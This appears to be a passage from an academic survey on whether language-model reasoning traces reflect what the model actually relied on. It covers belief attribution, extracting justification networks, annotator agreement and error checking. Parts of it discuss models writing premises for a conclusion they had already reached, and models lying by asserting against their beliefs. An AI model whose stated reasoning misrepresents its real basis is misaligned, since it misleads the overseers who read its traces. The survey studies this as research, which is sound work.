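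The kind of explanation someone needs depends on what they can check. Anyone who can follow Euclid's divisions can accept 21 as the answer, regardless of how the model got it. If a model recommends one job applicant over another and gives plausible reasons, the employer has no such proof and has good reason to ask whether the applicants' names affected the recommendation.

### Whether models believe anything

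The philosophical accounts above all concern beliefs, and some researchers deny that language models have any. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a bare model only predicts sequences, and that a simple question-answering system built on one does not properly have beliefs either. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise holds that models can produce coherent and often correct outputs without forming beliefs or weighing evidence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that literal meaning requires intentions that models cannot plausibly have. Even if they are right, a reader can still interpret the sentences as claims and check the logic, though the claims would not be the model's own.

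In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the opposite view. They accuse many sceptics of moving without argument from "it predicts text" to "it just predicts text", which is like concluding that a hundred-dollar bill has no value because it is dyed linen and cotton. They also deny that strange mistakes show a system has no mind, since children make plenty of them. Both replies are good, but they only remove objections and leave open whether a system that predicts text has beliefs.

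Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, offer a more specific test, which is that a state is a belief only if being false is enough to make it defective. Imagining something false, for example, is not a mistake. If a model is trained only to predict text, its internal states succeed when they help predict the text, even if the text is untrue, so they are not beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful answers may make truth a standard for these states, in which case they could be beliefs. As Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, human raters can reward only what they think is true, so the connection between the training and truth may be looser than the argument needs.

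Other theories put more weight on behavior. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that if a system has beliefs whenever it can be interpreted as having them, then agents built on language models have beliefs. It also notes that most philosophers of mind probably favor representationalism, which explains belief in terms of internal representations. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions that such representations should meet. Behavior also has to be stable enough to interpret, and the evidence for this was limited in 2024. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) found behavior in games to be suggestive but not decisive evidence, and *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) judged the evidence for degrees of belief inconclusive.

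Smolin and Wilder (2026) provide better evidence of stability in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, three about how likely something was and 13 calling for a decision. They then inferred a single number from some of the answers, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and tested whether it could predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put outcomes in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Predictions for weak models were much less accurate.

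This is good evidence that "belief" usefully describes capable models' behavior, though Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. The number may show how strongly a model suspects kidney disease, but it doesn't show which of the patient's details led to that suspicion.

Smolin and Wilder also examined whether a belief is a property of a model or of a particular run. They had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half the variation in the answers depended on which passage came before. A model may therefore hold the same conclusion for different reasons in different runs.

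### Replacing belief with a tendency to assert

Someone who rejects talk of belief can ask what makes a model likely to assert a claim. Hofweber and colleagues supply a way to measure this, although they intend it as a measure of belief. Ask the model "Is it the case that $p$?", and let $as(p)$ be the total probability of replies that assent and $ds(p)$ the total probability of replies that dissent. The measure is

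$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

An observer without token probabilities can estimate how likely the model is to assent by counting its replies, leaving out evasive ones. Suppose a user mentions a teacher when asking whether 91 is composite, and out of 100 replies, 72 assent, 18 dissent and 10 evade the question. The estimate is 72/90, or 0.8. If it falls to 0.1 when the user doesn't mention the teacher, then mentioning the teacher has a large effect on what the model asserts.

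Much of the analysis still applies with a tendency to assert in place of belief. Whether 91 = 7 × 13 supports the conclusion doesn't depend on belief. Causal and counterfactual accounts can be stated in terms of what raises the tendency to assert $p$, or what would maintain it if the actual cause were absent. The test with the four-year-old still helps to distinguish something like evidence from a mere trigger. Doxastic accounts work less well, because endorsing a reason becomes a tendency to assert "this reason supports $p$", which is another output that needs explaining. It also becomes hard to say that a model is justified in its conclusion, rather than that the conclusion has good support.

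The biggest loss is the ability to describe lying, which is asserting something contrary to what one believes. Hofweber and colleagues accept that their measure would fail for a model that can lie. Smolin and Wilder recover part of the distinction between assertion and belief by looking at decisions as well as assertions. If a model tells the user that 91 is composite but keeps choosing it when a task calls for a prime number, an observer has reason to doubt that the assertion reflects what guides its choices.

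## Extracting a network from a written reasoning trace

To judge whether a model relied on the reasons in its trace, researchers must first identify those reasons. A trace is ordinary prose, with repetitions, detours and loose uses of "so", and it can run to hundreds of sentences. Researchers therefore usually use a second language model, guided by prompts and a few fixed rules. Few programs carry out the full procedure, which is to split the trace into pieces, extract the claims, find each claim's premises among the earlier claims, merge restatements, mark missing premises, and verify the result.

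Suppose a user asks when they can return a library book, and a model writes this trace before answering:

> (1) Today is a public holiday, and it's also a Monday. (2) The library closes on Mondays. (3) It closes on public holidays too. (4) So it must be closed today. (5) It's closed, so the user will have to return the book tomorrow.

### Splitting the trace into claims

Sentence 1 contains two claims from the earlier library example, that today is a public holiday (C1) and that today is Monday (C3). Sentences 2 and 3 give the rules for Mondays (C4) and public holidays (C2). Sentence 4 contains C, that the library is closed. Sentence 5 repeats C and adds a new claim, D, that the user will have to return the book tomorrow. To extract these claims, the program has to recognize that "it" means the day in sentence 1 and the library in sentences 3 to 5.

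Many programs split traces less finely. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) start a new piece at words such as "so", "wait" and "however", and merge any piece shorter than 100 characters with the next one. This would split the library trace into two pieces, one with all the premises and one with both conclusions. On 545 real traces, 91.5% of the pieces matched GPT-5 Mini's division, and nearly all the others were too long.

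Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*, instead split the trace at blank lines and have a language model group the fragments into larger steps. The model proposes several groupings, and the program keeps the one that scores best on three criteria: similar content within a step, different content in neighboring steps, and a reasonable length.

The choice of rule greatly affects the size of the network. For questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, Xiong and colleagues got averages of about 12 to 19 steps per trace, depending on the model. Banfi and colleagues got an average of 62 pieces for another model on the same benchmark. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, split traces by sentence or clause and got an average of 456 pieces for one model on competition mathematics problems. The models and problems partly explain the difference,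 but the amount of text in a "step" also varies greatly among the three methods.

The network omits any justification that lies within a single piece of the trace. Even the fine-grained method of Lee and colleagues loses some justifications this way. Its instructions split "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" into a result and a plan, but keep a sentence whole if its premise follows its conclusion. "The library is closed, since it's a holiday" would therefore be one node, with no link between its two claims.

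Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) can be stricter about claims because they study traces of grid logic puzzles, where most of what a solver needs to write fits a few forms, such as "the cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9" in Sudoku. Their program searches for claims twice, once with fixed patterns, whose results a language model then completes, and once with a language model alone. A further check discards any claim that the surrounding text doesn't support.

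### Which premises "so" refers to

The "so" in sentence 4 signals a conclusion but doesn't identify its premises. At least four sets of justifications fit the text:

- $\{(\{C1, C2\}, C)\}$: the holiday is the reason, and Monday is an aside.
- $\{(\{C3, C4\}, C)\}$: Monday is the reason, and the holiday is an aside.
- $\{(\{C1, C2\}, C),\ (\{C3, C4\}, C)\}$: each is a separate reason.
- $\{(\{C1, C2, C3, C4\}, C)\}$: the model offers all four claims as a single joint reason.

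Most readers would probably record two separate reasons, because "too" in sentence 3 presents the holiday rule as an addition. But the wording allows the other readings, and so does the logic. Each pair is enough to establish C, but people sometimes give more premises than they need. The choice of reading determines whether C is still supported if the user replies that the library now opens on Mondays.

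A definition by Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, might seem to help. Their format, PARC, keeps the steps of a solution in order and attaches a set of premises to each. Let $P_i$ be the premises of step $s_i$, and let $F(s_i \mid P_i) = 1$ mean that one can verify $s_i$ from $P_i$ alone. They require that

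$$F(s_i \mid P_i) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad F(s_i \mid P_i \setminus \{s_j\}) = 0 \ \text{ for every } s_j \in P_i$$

In words, the premises must be enough to verify the step, and the step must become unverifiable if any one of them is removed. If each library claim is its own step, this excludes the set of all four, because C can still be verified without C1. But {C1, C2} and {C3, C4} both satisfy the definition, and PARC allows only one set per step.

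The definition also describes what would verify a step, which may differ from the support stated in the text. In the earlier reply about whether 91 is composite, the stated premise is the digit sum, but under PARC's definition the premise is 91 = 7 × 13, because only that verifies the conclusion. Someone checking the mathematics may prefer this result, but it omits the bad reason the model gave. Lee and colleagues adopt the same principle, so their network may also mix the reasons stated in the text with those that logic requires.

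Mukherjee and colleagues tested two ways of asking a language model for a step's premises, either requesting the whole set at once or asking about each earlier step in turn. They scored the answers by precision, the share of proposed premises that are correct, and recall, the share of correct premises that the model finds. Asked for the whole set, GPT-4o reached 86% precision and 94% recall on grade-school word problems. On harder competition problems, precision fell to 69%, but recall was still 90%. In a separate comparison of the two methods, asking about each step raised recall from 94% to 99% on one group of solutions but lowered precision from 89% to 75%.

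Mukherjee and colleagues care more about recall, because a missing premise can make a correct step impossible to verify. The solutions came from Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model, so these figures may overstate performance on long traces with many detours.

Asking about one premise at a time is awkward when premises support a conclusion only jointly. C1 doesn't establish C without C2, so the model has to judge whether C1 belongs to some sufficient set it hasn't yet assembled. If it answers yes for all four claims, the program records all four as one set.

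Other programs label pairs of steps instead of looking for sets of premises. Xiong and colleagues have a language model label each pair many times as support, contradiction or independence. They then subtract the share of contradiction votes from the share of support votes, and typically add a support link if the result is at least 0.4. With six votes for support, one for contradiction and three for independence, the result is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, which is high enough for a link. Repetition reduces the effect of random errors, but it can't correct a misreading that the model makes every time.

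Banfi and colleagues give each pair of steps one label, either "none" or one of five relations (inference, background, observation, meta-reflection and repetition), and a strength score from 0 to 10. The top scores are for cases where the later step follows from the earlier one alone, so neither C1's nor C2's link to C could get one.

Checking every pair of steps also takes a lot of computation, because a trace with 450 steps contains about 100,000 pairs. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reduce the work by limiting each step's candidate predecessors to the current line of reasoning and the ends of a few other branches. If a model abandons an approach but later reuses a result from the middle of it, the candidates may not include the right premise.

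The table compares how the six formats would handle the two reasons for C.

| Program | What a node contains | How it finds links | What happens to the two reasons for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | One step of a solution | Asks for a minimal set of earlier steps | One pair is lost, or both merge into one set |
| Xiong and colleagues | A group of paragraphs | Takes repeated votes on each pair | Arrows to C without any grouping |
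| Zhang and colleagues | A stretch of text, often several steps | Chooses predecessors from a limited pool | Arrows to C without any grouping |
| Lee and colleagues | A sentence or clause | Asks for all links into each node | Ungrouped arrows, unless the trace derives C twice |
| Berdoz and colleagues | One occurrence of a claim | Asks for one rule that derives the claim | One reason is lost, or both merge into one rule |
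| Banfi and colleagues | A passage between transition words | Labels every pair | Arrows to C without any grouping |

None of these formats can attach two separate justifications to one node, although a prompt could ask for a list of premise sets instead of a single set. Until a program does this, an extracted network is poor evidence about overdetermination, because it may show one reason where the trace gave two.

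All six programs also look for a sentence's premises only in the text before it. In the reply that opened with "The library is closed", they would find no premises for the first sentence, although the rest of the reply supports it.

### Restatements and gaps

After finding the links, a program must handle the repeated C in sentence 5. Berdoz and colleagues keep each occurrence of a claim and draw a link to it from the previous one, but for their measurements they merge repeats into the first occurrence. Merging makes it easy to see that D depends on the same C that was derived in sentence 4. However, their program looks for a derivation only once per distinct claim. If a trace derived C from the holiday and, ten sentences later, derived it again from Monday, the program would treat the second derivation as a repeat.

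Banfi and colleagues merge steps that express the same content, so their networks can contain loops. Merging affected 10.8% of the nodes in their traces. Lee and colleagues keep repeated statements separate but distinguish copies from independent derivations. They would therefore keep the two derivations of C as two linked nodes.

Merging sentences can cause errors when the same words occur under different assumptions. "The library is open" may be a conclusion in one place and follow only from "suppose it weren't a holiday" in another. A program that merges these sentences will make a hypothetical claim look like an asserted one. To avoid this, the program has to track where each assumption begins and ends.

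The step from C to D has a different problem. The fact that the library is closed today doesn't imply that the user must return the book tomorrow. The argument also needs two premises that the trace never states:

- P1: the user can return the book only when the library is open.
- P2: the library will be open tomorrow.

Berdoz and colleagues handle such cases by inserting an explicit placeholder for whatever is missing. With two placeholders and separate reasons for C, the library network becomes

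$$J = \{(\{C1, C2\}, C),\ (\{C3, C4\}, C),\ (\{C, P1, P2\}, D)\}$$

A placeholder has to remain visibly different from the claims in the trace, because the extraction program supplied it. A premise of the form "if C, then D" can close any gap, so completing an argument doesn't show that the argument was good. P1, for example, is false if the library has a drop box. The placeholder doesn't show whether the model considered this possibility and left P1 unsaid because it was obvious, or never considered drop boxes.

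### Checking claims and checking links

Logic puzzles allow an unusually strict test of the claims in a trace. Berdoz and colleagues have a working version of each puzzle, so a program can check claims about cells against the solution and claims about clues against the clues themselves. The program skips claims about a partly filled grid, such as "there is already a 4 in column 5", because tracking the model's partial solutions is unreliable. The skipped claims averaged less than 15% of the total for every model and puzzle size reported. An assumption doesn't count as an error if the trace explicitly refutes it.

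No program checks the links in the same way, so Berdoz and colleagues estimated their quality by inspecting 200 randomly chosen rule applications, each a conclusion and the premises the program had assigned to it. They found 151 (75.5%) fully correct. A single missing premise made an application count as wrong, and most of the 49 errors were missing premises rather than invented links.

This score is respectable for single justifications but a weak basis for following long arguments. If errors were independent and a conclusion depended on five successive rule applications, all five would be right only about a quarter of the time. In practice, errors probably cluster in difficult passages, so some long chains will be entirely correct and others will contain several mistakes.

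Checking the claims doesn't correct errors in the links between them. A model can place a symbol in the right cell for a bad reason, and the puzzle program will still mark the claim as correct. If the extraction program drops a premise, sound reasoning will look unsupported.

Berdoz and colleagues also ran their extraction three times on each of three traces, one from each of three models. They measured the overlap between two runs as the number of claims found by both, divided by the number found by either. The average overlap was between 0.79 and 0.98. With five other language models as extractors, the averages ranged from 0.65 to 0.98. The extracted claims are therefore fairly stable for some traces but can change noticeably between runs for others.

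### Sentences that are not claims

Real traces contain much that the library example leaves out, such as "let me double-check", "this is confusing" or "suppose $n$ is even". Lee and colleagues designed their annotation scheme to include such statements. It has eight types of node: planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection and conclusion. A further label, context, covers text from the user. The table groups the scheme's 14 types of link by function.

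| Function | Link types | What they connect |
|---|---|---|
| Support | infer | A premise to its result |
| Conflict | attack | A statement to a later one that contradicts or corrects it |
| Same content | restate, support | A statement to a later copy, or to a later statement of the same thing that the model derived independently |
| Detail | elaborate-fact, exemplify | A fact to a more specific fact, or an idea to an example |
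| Planning | proceed, decompose, execute, verify, backtrack | Plans to what prompted them, to smaller or alternative plans, and to the steps that carry them out |
| Comment | positive, negative, uncertain | A step to a later remark that approves, rejects or doubts it |

In the library trace, "infer" would link the first three sentences to sentence 4, and "restate" would link sentence 4 to the start of sentence 5. The name "support" is confusing because in this scheme it means agreement between two derivations, while the link from premises to the conclusion they support is called "infer".

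A justification network needs only some of these types. "Infer" supplies its justifications, "attack" supplies many of its attacks, and the two links for identical content show what to merge. The network leaves out plans and expressions of doubt because they don't make a conclusion more likely to be true, but they can still affect what the model writes next. For example, "Let me check whether there's a drop box" doesn't support any conclusion, but it could change the answer, so an influence network may need to include it.

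### Measuring agreement and accuracy

To see whether people could apply this scheme consistently, four members of Lee and colleagues' team annotated 31 traces by hand. The traces were answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry questions and contained about 2,100 steps. Two people labeled each trace independently, using the same division into steps. The team then measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed amount of disagreement, $D_o$, with the amount $D_e$ that would occur by chance:

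$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.885 for node types and 0.919 for links. For links, the annotators labeled pairs of steps, and "no link" was one of the possible labels. Most pairs have no link, so two people who placed links at random would still agree on most pairs. Alpha corrects for this, so a score of 0.919 means that the annotators disagreed about 8% as often as they would have by chance.

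This is very high agreement for such a detailed scheme, but the annotators had helped develop it, and the shared division into steps removed one source of disagreement. Some sentences were still hard to classify. For example, when one trace proposed using the midpoint formula to find a point's coordinates, one annotator classified this as reasoning and another as planning. Disagreements like this one often led to disagreements about links.

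Lee and colleagues then had language models annotate the same traces and scored them against the human version, using F1. This combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose the human network contains four links into C, and a program draws three, two of which are right. The program's precision is 2/3, its recall is 1/2, and its F1 is 0.57. F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high.

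The best scores were 0.865 for node types and 0.646 for links. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.646 would mean that the program missed about a third of the human links and that about a third of its own links were wrong. Linking the right steps but choosing the wrong type of link counted as an error. Programs are therefore much better at identifying the type of a step than at linking it correctly to other steps. The weakest of the five models scored only 0.425 on links, so the choice of extractor also matters.

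The human score of 0.919 and the program's 0.646 are not directly comparable because they are different measures. On alpha, the best program scored 0.677 against the human annotations, so it disagreed with people about four times as often as people disagreed with one another.

Lee and colleagues then annotated 1,260 traces automatically, covering five models and nearly 248,000 steps, for about $2,600. For 289 of these, the model with the best link score repeatedly failed to respond, so they used a weaker one. When a person reviewed and edited 30 automatic annotations, the originals scored 0.909 for nodes and 0.869 for links against the edited versions. These scores are higher partly because an editor will often accept a plausible link that they wouldn't have drawn themselves. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that annotation from scratch would probably give lower agreement.

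They also examined how automatic division into steps differed from human division. The differences almost always arose where one split a sentence that the other left whole, and the program did this nearly twice as often as people did. The overall shape of the network usually stayed the same.

Banfi and colleagues report that their program chose the right label for 85.3% of 95 sampled pairs, but this can't be compared with the 0.646 either. The right label was the majority vote of three annotators: a member of the team, an outside participant and a Claude model. The pairs came from only three traces, and the team selected them non-randomly so that most of the labels the program used were well represented.

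This makes the sample useful for checking individual labels. Of 20 pairs that the program labeled as inference, the annotators agreed on 18 and chose another kind of link for the other two. The sample is much less useful for estimating how many links the program missed. Of 19 pairs that it labeled "none", the annotators saw a link in three. The three traces contain 4,776 possible pairs. If the program had labeled 4,000 of them "none" and been wrong equally often, it would have missed about 630 links, nearly as many as the 776 it drew. An estimate based on 19 pairs could be far too high or too low, but 85.3% accuracy on a balanced sample is compatible with a very incomplete network.

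### Implicit and invented links

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) extracts causal claims from language models' reasoning in order to criticize that reasoning. In an audit of 50 traces, its extraction program found 82% of the causal links with 91% precision. It extracted 28 traces cleanly and had some difficulty with the other 22.

The most common difficulty, in 14 traces, was an implicit link, where the reasoning depended on a causal connection but the text didn't name the things involved or specify which caused which. A similar line in a library trace might be "It's Monday, and you know what the library is like." A program that looks for explicit statements can't supply the missing rule that a reader can infer. When Chang and Geng matched phrases by meaning instead of wording, recall improved by about five percentage points in early tests, but the program also found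 more false links.

Another six traces contained what Chang and Geng call hallucinated links. In their example, a model judging whether a training program had worked wrote that regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones) was evidence of a "natural ceiling effect". The extraction program recorded a causal link from the ceiling effect to regression to the mean. Chang and Geng count this link as hallucinated because the scenario given to the model mentions no ceiling effect.

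But the reasoning model introduced the ceiling effect, and the extraction program correctly extracted it. A stated network should include bad reasons if the text contains them, so this case isn't the kind of extraction error that matters here. If some of the other five are similar, the count overstates how often the program invents links. Anyone who reports hallucinated links should say whether they checked them against the trace or the facts of the problem.

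The example also shows that a causal link and a justification can run in opposite directions. Fire causes smoke, so smoke is a reason to believe there is a fire. Similarly, in the trace, regression to the mean was used as evidence for the ceiling effect, while the extracted causal link ran from the ceiling effect to regression to the mean. Chang and Geng's figures are therefore only indirect evidence about how well a program can extract justifications.

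### What agreement between annotators shows

When annotators independently draw nearly the same network, the text has a fairly definite reading, at least for people who know the scheme. Agreement matters because if readers couldn't agree on what reasons a trace gives for its conclusion, there would be no single stated network to compare with the model's basis for that conclusion.

Annotators' agreement about the links in a trace doesn't show that the model used those links. A model that recalls that the greatest common divisor is 21 and writes out Euclid's divisions anyway can produce the same trace as a model that needs the divisions to find the answer. Annotators will then draw the same network for both models and agree equally well about each.

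Adding annotators would not show whether the extracted network matches the model's actual reasoning, because they would all read the same trace and could agree but be wrong. If a language model does the extraction, perfect agreement with the human annotations would show only that it reads traces as people do. Checking the claims against a puzzle's solution would show whether they are correct, but not what led the model that wrote the trace to them.

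People use words like "so" to introduce a conclusion that follows from what they have just said, and language models learn this pattern from human text. A model can reproduce it whether it derived the conclusion from those premises or settled on the conclusion before writing them. Readers will draw the same link in both cases because these words conventionally mark an inference.

Lee and colleagues propose their annotations only as a "ground truth for human perception" of a trace. They found that the annotated links matched poorly with measurements of how much one step affects another.

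## Using an extracted network to find errors

Finding an error in a trace requires only the text, so an extracted network can help even if it shows little about what the model relied on. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an algebra example in which x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. A model copies the fraction as 3/5, derives 5x = 9x − 20, and concludes that x = 5. The first step is a copying error. The second is a miscalculation, since 3(3x − 7) is 9x − 21. The third is a propagated error, meaning that it follows correctly from the second step but is still wrong, because the correct answer is x = 14.

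A plain list shows only that all three steps are wrong. A network records each claim's premises, so a checker can test separately whether x = 5 follows from 5x = 9x − 20 and whether 5x = 9x − 20 is sound. The checker can then follow the links forward from an error to see whether the answer depends on it.

### Leaving out unsound premises

One way to check a step is to ask a language model whether it follows from everything before it. This works badly after an error, because x = 5 does follow from what came before, including the error. You et al. therefore remove unsound claims from the premises as the check proceeds.

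Their method starts with base claims, which come from the question and which it takes as true. The claims that the model adds are derived claims. A second language model acts as judge and estimates the probability $E(P, H)$ that a set of premises $P$ entails a claim $H$. The program takes the derived claims in order. For each one, it asks the judge how strongly the claims kept so far support it, then keeps the claim with that probability. A claim that scores 0.2 therefore becomes a premise for later steps in about one run out of five. After many runs, the program averages each claim's scores:

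$$\hat{\tau}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(K_k^{(i)}, D_k)$$

Here $D_k$ is the $k$-th derived claim, $N$ is the number of runs, and $K_k^{(i)}$ is the set of claims that run $i$ had kept before reaching $D_k$.

Suppose a user says that the library closes on public holidays, that it has no drop box, and that a nearby school is closed today. A model reasons that today is a public holiday (D1), so the library is closed (D2), so the user can't return a book today (D3). The probabilities in this example are invented. The judge scores D1 at 0.2, because schools close for many reasons. It scores D2 at 1.0 if D1 is among the premises and 0.1 if not, and D3 at 0.9 with D2 and 0 without it.

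In 1,000 runs, the program keeps D1 about 200 times. It keeps D2 in all of those runs and in about 80 of the other 800. The averages are

$$\tau_1 = 0.2$$

$$\tau_2 = 0.2 \times 1.0 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28$$

$$\tau_3 = 0.28 \times 0.9 + 0.72 \times 0 \approx 0.25$$

| Claim | Score if the judge sees all earlier claims | Score if unsound claims can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| D1: today is a public holiday | 0.2 | 0.2 |
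| D2: the library is closed | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| D3: the user can't return the book today | 0.9 | 0.25 |

With a pass mark of 0.5, the simpler check flags only D1, while the other flags all three.

A low score means that a claim lacks support, but the claim may still be true. If the user had also said that today is Monday and that the library closes on Mondays, D2 would score 1.0 in every run, with or without D1. Because the method gives the judge every claim it has kept, it handles this second reason for D2 correctly but doesn't show which premises D2 rests on. It needs the claims from an extracted network but none of the links.

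You and colleagues also prove a guarantee. For $m$ derived claims, if

$$N \geq \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every average is within $\varepsilon$ of the value that unlimited runs would give. Ten derived claims need 265 runs when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, though the program saves work by reusing the judge's answer whenever the same premises recur. They describe this as certifying soundness, but the guarantee covers only sampling error. If the judge wrongly believes that a closed school proves a public holiday, more runs will only make the wrong score more precise.

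The method did best on artificial proofs built from rules such as "if I have AZ, I can derive DG". Each proof used one rule that didn't exist, which made every later step unsound. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the method scored 0.90 on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps. The same judge scored 0.49 when it saw all earlier claims. On two existing benchmarks the gap was much smaller, at 0.64 against 0.60 and 0.71 against 0.70. A smaller judge did slightly better on both when it saw all earlier claims. You and colleagues explain that these benchmarks contain few propagated errors and don't always label them. The extra runs are therefore mainly useful for finding every step that an error has made unsound.

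### Stopping at the first error

Fang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Graph of Verification*, use a simpler rule. A claim passes only if all its premises have passed and the judge accepts the claim given those premises:

$$T(c) = \big(T(p) \text{ for every premise } p \text{ of } c\big) \wedge \text{Verify}(c \mid \text{premises})$$

The check stops at the first failure, so in the school example it would reject D1 and never reach D2. It shows where a solution first goes wrong, but not whether later steps have independent support.

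The rule also treats all the arrows into a claim as joint premises. In the earlier example of a holiday that falls on a Monday, it would reject the conclusion if the holiday premise failed, even though the Monday premises are enough to support it on their own.

Fang and colleagues also varied how much text they gave the judge. In one task, a solution starts with a row of numbers and adds each neighboring pair to make the next row, until only one number remains. Half the solutions contained one wrong digit. The score combined the share of correct solutions that the judge accepted with the share of faulty ones in which it found the first error. On solutions that started with eight numbers, which require 28 additions, a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters scored 98.1 when it checked each sum using only its two inputs and 49.5 when it checked the whole solution at once.

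For ordinary mathematical prose, they checked one paragraph at a time and supplied all the earlier paragraphs that had passed. On one set of advanced problems, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.7 this way, against 66.5 with the minimal premises that Mukherjee and colleagues' method extracts. Exact premises clearly help when the problem's structure supplies them, but when a program has to extract them from prose, a missing premise may do more harm than some irrelevant text. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the two methods also divide the solutions differently.

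### Following errors to the answer

Many errors in long traces do not connect to the final answer. Lee and colleagues had a language model judge the reasoning steps in their networks, using the steps up to two links back as context, and then followed the links forward from each error. In traces from three reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, 79.6% of erroneous steps had no path to the final answer, 6.0% connected to a correct answer, and 14.4% connected to a wrong one. These figures weight each combination of model and test equally. Weighting all 8,134 errors equally instead gives 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%.

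An extraction program that misses links will make some errors look unconnected, so the team inspected 30 apparently unconnected errors by hand. Only three looked unconnected because of a missing link. Twelve belonged to approaches the model had abandoned, and the model had explicitly corrected another ten. Three depended on an assumption it later rejected, and the last two were irrelevant facts.

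The split between errors that feed correct and wrong answers is less reliable. When a different language model annotated one set of mathematics traces, the share of errors that were unconnected barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%, but the share feeding a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. Of 153 steps the judge had flagged, human reviewers thought 30 contained no error, so some of the "errors" that fed correct answers may have been sound steps.

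Discarding every trace that contains an error would still throw away many good solutions. A checker with limited time should start with the errors that have a path to the answer. The model's own remarks also give some guidance. The same judge marked as correct 78% of the steps that a model later approved, 66% of those it expressed uncertainty about, and 46% of those it rejected.

### What an unconnected error can still do

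An error may have affected a model's answer even if the network shows no path from the error to the answer. Suppose a user asks how to return a book this afternoon, and a model writes: "The desk closes at 3 and it's already 4, so the desk is no use. There's a drop box by the entrance that's always open, so the user can return the book there." In fact, the desk closes at 5. A justification network would show no path from the false closing time to the answer, because the closing time supports only the remark that the desk is no use, while the answer rests on the drop box. But if the model had known the right time, it might have sent the user to the desk.

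Someone checking the answer can ignore the error because the argument for the drop box still holds, but an explanation of why the model gave this answer has to account for it. The same could be true of the twelve inspected errors from abandoned approaches, because a mistake in an approach can lead a model to abandon it. Even an error that the model corrects can affect what follows, for example by prompting it to check other steps.

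Lee and colleagues found a mismatch between stated links and measured influence. For two of their models, they blocked access to one step at a time and measured how much the token probabilities in each later step changed. These measurements did not predict the links in the text significantly better than choosing the nearest earlier steps did. The team then inspected 30 pairs of steps that had some of the strongest measured influence but no direct link. Seven were annotation mistakes, and in the other 23 the steps were either unconnected or connected only through other steps.

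Those pairs show that a missing link is only weak evidence that a step had no influence. They were not chosen for containing errors, though, and blocking a step in a finished trace doesn't show what the model would have written without it. To find out whether a particular error mattered, an observer has to correct or remove it and let the model continue.

The opposite inference is also unreliable. A model that has memorized that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21 could make a mistake in a step of Euclid's algorithm and still write 21. The text would connect the mistake to the answer, even though the mistake had no effect on it.

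### Judging a trace by its shape

Checking every claim is slow, so some researchers have looked for warning signs in the network as a whole. Berdoz and colleagues propose a flow-efficiency score. One unit of flow starts out divided equally among the claims that have no premises. Each claim passes on whatever it receives, in equal shares, along its outgoing links. If $q(v)$ is claim $v$'s share of all the flow through the network's claims, the spread of the flow is its entropy:

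$$H = -\sum_{v} q(v)\log q(v)$$

The score compares this with the number of claims in the network, $|V|$, and the smallest number needed to state the solution, $|C^*|$:

$$\eta = \frac{\log|V| - H}{\log|V| - \log|C^*|}$$

Take the library network with a plain arrow from each of its four premises to the conclusion. Each premise starts with a quarter of a unit, and the conclusion receives a whole unit. The total is two units, so each premise has a share of 1/8 and the conclusion has 1/2. With base-2 logarithms, $H = 4 \times \tfrac{1}{8} \times 3 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = 2$. One claim states the solution, so

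$$\eta = \frac{\log_2 5 - 2}{\log_2 5 - \log_2 1} \approx \frac{0.32}{2.32} \approx 0.14$$

If the trace also contains three stray claims about the library's café, age and architect, the score falls to about 0.09, as intended. But a straight chain of deductions, in which each claim has one premise and leads to one conclusion, scores exactly 0. Every claim in it carries the same flow, so the entropy is as high as it can be for that number of claims, even though Berdoz and colleagues associate low entropy with reasoning that follows a single path. The formula gives higher scores to networks in which many claims converge on a few. The score does not depend on whether any claim is true.

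In 85 traces that solved a puzzle called Tents, the score had a correlation of 0.33 with the share of correct claims (95% interval 0.16 to 0.49). Its correlation with token count was −0.05 (−0.23 to 0.13), so it isn't just another measure of length. Token count was better at identifying error-prone traces, though. It had a correlation of −0.58 with the share of correct claims, so longer traces tended to contain a larger share of errors. Berdoz and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since harder puzzles produce longer traces. Difficulty is probably part of the explanation, but the relationship also held among puzzles of the same size.

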